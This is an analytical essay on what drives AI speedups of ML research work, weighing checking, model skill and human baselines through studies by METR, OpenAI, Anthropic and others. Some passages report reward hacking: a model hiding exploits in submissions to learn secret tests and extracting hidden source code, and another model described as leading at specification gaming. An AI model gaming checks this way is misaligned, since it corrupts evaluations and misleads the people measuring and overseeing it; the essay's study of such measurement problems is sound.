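Faster checking hardly matters for the kernel, because checking was already a small part of the work. For the paper, faster checking matters more than a better model. For the maintainer, it raises the speedup by about 18% at the original success rate and by 28% once the model succeeds 90% of the time. Checking therefore becomes a larger share of the remaining work as models improve.

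Doubling the time a task takes by hand always increases the speedup at least as much as halving the checking time, because it halves all the overhead relative to the work. This doesn't prove that the human baseline matters more, since the ranking depends on how large a change in each factor we consider, and the two have no common unit. Checking can take from a second to several months, while two competent people rarely differ by more than a few times in how long they need for the same task.

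In real tasks, the factors also change together. A task that takes longer by hand usually has more steps, and an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and 200 steps only 13% of the time. Longer tasks offer a larger possible saving, but the lower success rate may cancel it.

"The factor that carries the most weight" can therefore mean at least three things. One is the factor with the largest average effect, which a company would need to know to estimate how much time AI will save across all its work. Which factor that is depends on the mix of tasks and how much each factor varies among them. In METR's trial, nearly all the work was on mature projects with strict standards, so ease of checking could explain little of why AI helped on some tasks and not on others, even if easy checking was essential to all of them.

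It can also mean the factor with the largest effect in one case, which a team needs to know when deciding what to fix. In the invented table, that factor would be the model's success rate for the kernel. For the paper, checking would have a larger effect than the model. If the kernel's test accepts wrong answers, a better test would help more than improving either.

Finally, it can mean any condition without which the other factors don't matter. If the model never succeeds, AI wastes time no matter how quick the check is. If the overhead takes longer than doing the task by hand, even a perfect model can't help. And if the check accepts anything, people can measure an enormous speedup without producing any correct work. Maintainers in early 2025 often had the first two problems, and Sakana AI's kernels had the third.

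## Comparisons that change one factor at a time

Kernel writing, paper writing and open-source maintenance differ in almost everything, including the people, the models, the checks and the standard the work has to meet, so someone can fit nearly any explanation to the three cases. A study that changes only one factor makes that much harder. A few studies of ML work come close to this. They mostly change the model, probably because a model is easier to swap than a person's knowledge of a codebase.

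### Same task, different models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time.

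METR found how long people with Fable 5 needed to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. They needed roughly 4.4 hours, which is a speedup of 1.8 (8 / 4.4). This method converts a faster script into hours of human work, which almost none of the kernel studies did.

Everyone worked on the same script and aimed at the same measure, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. Skilled or well-prepared people were no more likely to get Fable 5, except by chance, so the difference probably comes from the model. This supports the skill explanation, but the difference could come from several features of the model, such as how often it is right, how fast it responds and how long it can work unattended.

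The 1.8 compares one AI model with another, because all participants had one or the other. The speedup over working without AI is 1.8 times whatever speedup Opus 4.6 gives. That would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 made no difference, 3.6 if it doubled people's speed, and about 1.5 if it slowed them as much as the tools in METR's first developer trial did.

The ratio also depends on the target. If people with Opus 4.6 made all their progress in the first 5 hours and then got stuck, they would have reached the target in 5 hours, not 8, and the fairer ratio would be 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1. METR presents the work as a pilot, and its notes get less review than its other research.

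Speeding up a script also favours a better model, because the runtime is a number available as soon as the script finishes. The pilot fits the invented kernel example in the previous section, where a higher success rate helped most, but it can't show how much a better model helps when checking takes weeks.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives more detail on what the extra skill consists of. Models had to train an image classifier as fast as possible on CIFAR, a standard set of small pictures. Each solution's score came from 200 runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas.

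The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two older models couldn't add anything to the newest record-setting program and so started from an earlier one. The title also describes Fable as leading at "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. If that's right, using a more skilled model doesn't remove the need for a sound check and may increase it.

Most of these comparisons lack a human baseline. The best available one comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost people about $2,500 in labour and computing power. The estimate draws on interviews with two of the most active contributors and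 on an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each step.

This gives anyone testing an agent a price to beat. The total improvement is about 33-fold, or roughly 350 steps of 1% each, so the whole project would have cost almost $900,000 at that price. But the early steps were presumably much cheaper than the recent ones, and an agent that starts from today's record has to make the more expensive kind. Comparing its cost with an average price therefore makes it look worse than it is.

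### Same work, different checks

The clearest evidence on soundness comes from a METR (2026) evaluation that changed only the scoring and kept the model and its attempts the same. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human hours, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

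| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The model appears able to handle nearly seven weeks of full-time work if every solution that passes the tests is accepted, but only a day and a half once cheating is taken into account. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Even the lowest may be too high, since METR could only count the cheating it noticed.

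These figures describe what the model can do alone and don't measure anyone's time, but they show that an unsound check can distort results by far more than most models differ. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 gave a factor of 1.8, while the choice of how to count cheating gave a factor of 24.

The problem seems to be growing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cheating is one likely reason. Another is that METR's tasks are too short for the newest models, which also affected the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

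An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect shows a smaller effect of the same kind. The company ran many agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun where the goal is to reach a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible, rather than as few minutes. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to meet Prime Intellect's stricter standard. Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker agents, got down to 3,240.

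Kimi K2.7 saved 50 steps compared with the baseline measured under the same acceptance bar, but it would appear to have saved only 10 compared with the published baseline of 3,250 steps. Moving the bar changed the baseline by 40 steps, almost as much as the agent saved in more than a day of work. Someone comparing agents across leaderboards with different rules could easily conclude that a model is weaker when it was only held to a stricter standard.

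The models differed by less than that at the lower end of the table. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps, six fewer than Kimi K2.7, and GLM 5.3 set no record. But the agents ran in different software and for different lengths of time, so even that gap may not come from the models.

### Same models, different kinds of work

The task-property explanation is about differences between tasks, so the most direct test is to give the same models different kinds of work. The richest data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research work without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, at 35% of launching them and at 25% of writing code for inference and serving. (Inference is the running of a finished model, so this code determines how quickly users get answers.)

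TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories from August to October 2026: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI measured success rates but did not time anyone, so the table uses the time account to work out the possible speedups at these rates. It assumes that a person redoes every failed task by hand. The last column also assumes that specifying, waiting and checking together take 20% as long as doing the task by hand, which is an invented figure.

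| Kind of work | Agent success rate | Highest possible speedup | Speedup with 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Communication | 69% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Analysis | 58% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Research infrastructure | 43% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is evidence against the training claim. If models were most skilled where programs can score the work, inference code should be near the top of this list and communication near the bottom. Inference code resembles kernel writing, which a program can score, while communication has no good automatic score.

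The order could have other explanations. Code that serves millions of users has to meet a very high standard, while an internal summary may only need to be clear. Inference code at OpenAI also depends on a private codebase that the model may know little about, as in the unwritten-context explanation. And monitoring tasks may be shorter. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, so length matters.

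The success rates could also be misleading because some kinds of work are harder to check. A serving bug shows up when the code runs, but a poor summary may go unnoticed, so communication could owe part of its 69% to a lenient check. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's trend over time is easier to interpret. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Research tasks can't have become twice as easy to check in seven months. Better models are the more likely cause, though researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over.

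METR (2026) set up a similar contrast on a small scale in September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It gave the model five tasks over ten business days. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, which can be scored by time. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments, where the score depends on people's judgment. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

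Comparing the same model on a timed task and one scored by human raters is a good idea, but the two scores have no common unit. If a model trains a network 20% faster and agrees with the raters on 70% of arguments, we can't tell which task it does better. A group of people would have to attempt both tasks, with and without the model, before the comparison could support or weaken any of the explanations. Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, which affects the summary's independence but not the design.

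*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compares different types of work within the same project, using the same model. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, run in different software, failed in the same ways.

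The agents misjudged what makes a paper publishable and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research design. They also handled dead ends badly, paid too little attention to computing resources and drifted from their instructions.

This result supports the task-property, novelty and acceptance-bar explanations equally well. Code is easy to test and research judgment isn't, but engineering is also the part of research with the most examples to learn from and the clearest instructions. The study used only two papers. The judges had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred work that resembled their own. The study does weaken the claim that good engineering is enough to produce good research.

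An Epoch AI test is more directly relevant to the acceptance bar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

A model can thus be the best available on tasks with an answer key and still produce work that a small research organisation wouldn't accept, as the acceptance-bar explanation predicts. However, the benchmarks and the work differ in more than the standard for acceptable output, so the whole gap can't be attributed to that standard. Work below the bar may also still provide a speedup, since fixing a weak draft may be much faster than writing one.

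### Many tasks from one project

*Atria Dawn* (2026), from a team with contacts at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduces a language model for research and engineering. It also examines how the team built the model, using logs from the AI agents and 769 task records from 56 participants. The study is the closest thing to a broad sample of real ML work, but its task ratings are self-reports by the people who built the model.

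Participants rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. That supports the human-baseline explanation, because the benefit is largest where people could not have done the work in reasonable time. It also makes an average speedup almost meaningless. Suppose nine tasks each took an hour with AI, and six of them would have taken 1.5 hours by hand. The average speedup then depends mostly on the time assumed for the other three, which were infeasible without AI.

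The other three were "infeasible". If we leave them out, the speedup is 1.5. If we assume that each would have taken 20 hours, it is (9 + 60) / 9, or about 7.7. The work is the same in both cases, so the choice between the two figures depends on whether anyone would have done those three tasks by hand. The tasks that developers held back from METR's second trial raise the same problem.

The calculation also counts only completed tasks. If AI failed on many ambitious tasks that people also couldn't have done, those failures would be left out, and the share of successes that were "infeasible" would be weak evidence of how often such tasks are worth trying.

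The division of labour is more informative. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people kept most of the final decisions. The team's explanation is that experienced researchers can rule out a bad idea before anyone has run the experiment. This fits the feedback-loop half of the task-property explanation. When an experiment takes days, an agent can't learn much by trial and error, so judging ideas in advance matters more. However, the team didn't test this by comparing fast experiments with slow ones.

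The model is a small test of the training claim. Its makers trained it only on work with outcomes they could verify externally, through tests, measurements, file contents, source evidence or criteria people defined. If practice on verified work produces skill at verifiable tasks, the model should do best on benchmarks with automatic scores.

The results are mixed. The model had the highest reported score of the seven compared on a cybersecurity benchmark and on several tests of using tools and finding information online. It came second to last on GDPval and JobBench, two benchmarks of professional work, where quality is harder to judge. But it also did poorly on tasks that programs can check, coming last of the six models with a reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and second to last on a demanding set of software tasks. Different starting models and amounts of training could explain much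 of this, and the rival models had probably also trained on verified tasks.

In one demonstration, the model sped up a kernel for an operation in Gated Delta Networks, a language-model design. It measured its own code, found that launching the kernel took too long, and switched from Triton to CUDA. Across seven batch sizes, the new version ran 1.46 times as fast as the original. The team notes that this isn't a final score, because 52 of 54 formal tests had passed when the published record ended. The report is more careful than Sakana AI's first announcement, and the gain is much smaller.

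### A whole laboratory

Studies of single tasks can't show what happens when AI helps with all of a company's work to different degrees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews.

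METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch. According to the assessment, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

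This is a before-and-after comparison within one company, and many things change in a company over a year. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and that little of the gain came from agents working entirely on their own.

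Infobae also reports METR's caveat that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. This is the most relevant point for the task-property explanation. For example, suppose half of what makes a model better is easy to check and has been improving twice as fast as before, while the other half has been improving at the old rate. Overall progress would then be 1.5 times as fast as before, but the index would show it as twice as fast.

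If the training claim is right, we should see something like this, because models get the most useful practice on the kind of task the index contains. But the assessment can't confirm the claim without a matching index of tasks that are hard to check. METR also lists other ways the estimate could be wrong. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, in which case the estimate would be too low.

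Anthropic staff reported a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticising its sample size, questions and framing.

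The two numbers measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Under Greenblatt's rough 0.55th-power rule, which Kwa used, a true 12-fold gain in research labour would make the lab 12^0.55, or about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Running the rule backwards gives the labour gain that fits METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it raises the pace by a factor of 1.8, and

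1.8^(1/0.55) ≈ 2.9

This is close to the 2.8 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output, but the agreement may be luck. Putting METR's 1.3 and 3 through the same steps gives a possible labour gain of about 1.5 to 5.7, and the 0.55 is a guess.

The headline figure is less certain for two more reasons. First, it depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Second, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up research there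 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

The assessment gives moderate evidence that AI can speed up ML research across a whole organisation, but it offers little help in choosing between explanations because skill, checking and the human baseline all contribute to a single number.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates the effect of a sound check from the effect of knowing the code. In such an experiment, the same people would use the same model on comparable ML tasks. Each task would be randomly assigned to have a sound or a weak check and to come from familiar or unfamiliar code. Some tasks would not allow AI, to provide a human baseline.

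To vary the check, researchers could write two test suites for each task. The weak one might use a single input shape and a loose tolerance, as the original KernelBench did. The sound one would add awkward shapes and use a tolerance suited to the task. Before the experiment, they would run a set of deliberately wrong solutions through both suites to measure what share each accepts. Both suites must take the same time to run, since a slower one would also lengthen the feedback loop.

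Participants should know that tests can be incomplete, but not which suite they have. Someone who knows that the tests are weak will read the code more carefully, so the experiment would partly measure caution.

Familiarity is harder to assign at random, because a maintainer's knowledge of a library takes years to develop. One solution is to recruit maintainers from two ML libraries of similar size, draw tasks from both, and give each task to one maintainer from each library. Each task is then familiar to one of them and new to the other, so differences in difficulty between tasks affect the familiar and unfamiliar groups equally. Maintainers learn the other library as they work on it, so each should do only a few tasks there.

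At the end, reviewers who don't know who did the work, or with what tools, would apply one strict standard to all of it, including work done by hand, since people make mistakes too. People would repair any faulty work, and the repair time would count. Without this review, the weak tests would also lower the standard for accepting work.

The example below uses assumed numbers to show what such an experiment might find. A task takes 60 minutes by hand on one's own project and 150 on someone else's. Specifying and waiting take 15 minutes, and checking takes 10 minutes on familiar code and 20 on unfamiliar code. The AI is right 70% of the time, and people make no mistakes by hand. The weak tests miss half of the AI's errors, and repairing each missed error later takes 1.5 times as long as doing the task by hand.

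| Code | Tests | Time by hand | Time with AI until the tests pass | Apparent speedup | Time including later repairs | Real speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own project | Sound | 60 min | 43 min | 1.4 | 43 min | 1.4 |
| Own project | Weak | 60 min | 34 min | 1.8 | 48 min | 1.3 |
| Someone else's | Sound | 150 min | 80 min | 1.9 | 80 min | 1.9 |
| Someone else's | Weak | 150 min | 58 min | 2.6 | 91 min | 1.6 |

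Weak tests raise the apparent speedup and lower the real one. With these invented numbers, familiarity changes the real speedup more than the tests do. If repairing a missed error takes five times as long as doing the task by hand, the tests change it more than familiarity does, and the real speedup with weak tests falls below 1, to 0.8 on one's own project and 0.9 on someone else's. The experiment would measure these values.

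If the real speedup depends mostly on checking, it should be clearly higher with sound tests on both familiar and unfamiliar code. If it depends mostly on the human baseline, it should be higher on unfamiliar code with either kind of test. The most interesting result would be that weak tests reduce the speedup only on unfamiliar code. That would mean maintainers notice bad work that the tests let through, so their familiarity acts as a second check. If the skill explanation is right, both effects should be small compared with the change when researchers repeat the experiment with a better model.

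Such an experiment would have to be large. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and still gave a wide confidence interval. If the new experiment had equally noisy data, it would need about 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that sound tests make the speedup 25% larger. It would need this many because it compares two speedups, each based on half the tasks. Detecting a difference of that size between the tests' effect on familiar code and their effect on unfamiliar code would take about 4,000 tasks. At two hours per task and the $150 an hour that METR first paid, 1,000 tasks would cost $300,000 in pay.

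The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a much cheaper study. Engineers would complete a fixed set of 50 tasks with the latest AI, averaging about an hour each, and researchers would estimate how long each task takes without AI. The study would cost around $10,000 for each new model, and the post recommends swapping engineers between tasks. Developers in METR's first trial forecast task lengths fairly well, so estimated baselines may be usable. But the design doesn't vary how the work is checked or how well engineers know the code, so it would only track how the speedup changes from model to model.

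The harder problem is finding people willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that this already weakened METR's second trial. Assigning fixed tasks stops people from holding back the ones they want to do with AI, but they can still decline to take part.

METR's fine-tuning pilot suggests getting around this by giving everyone AI but having the control group use an older model. Researchers could then measure whether sound tests or familiar code make a better model more useful. To measure whether either model is better than working without AI, they would still need at least some participants to do some of the tasks without it.
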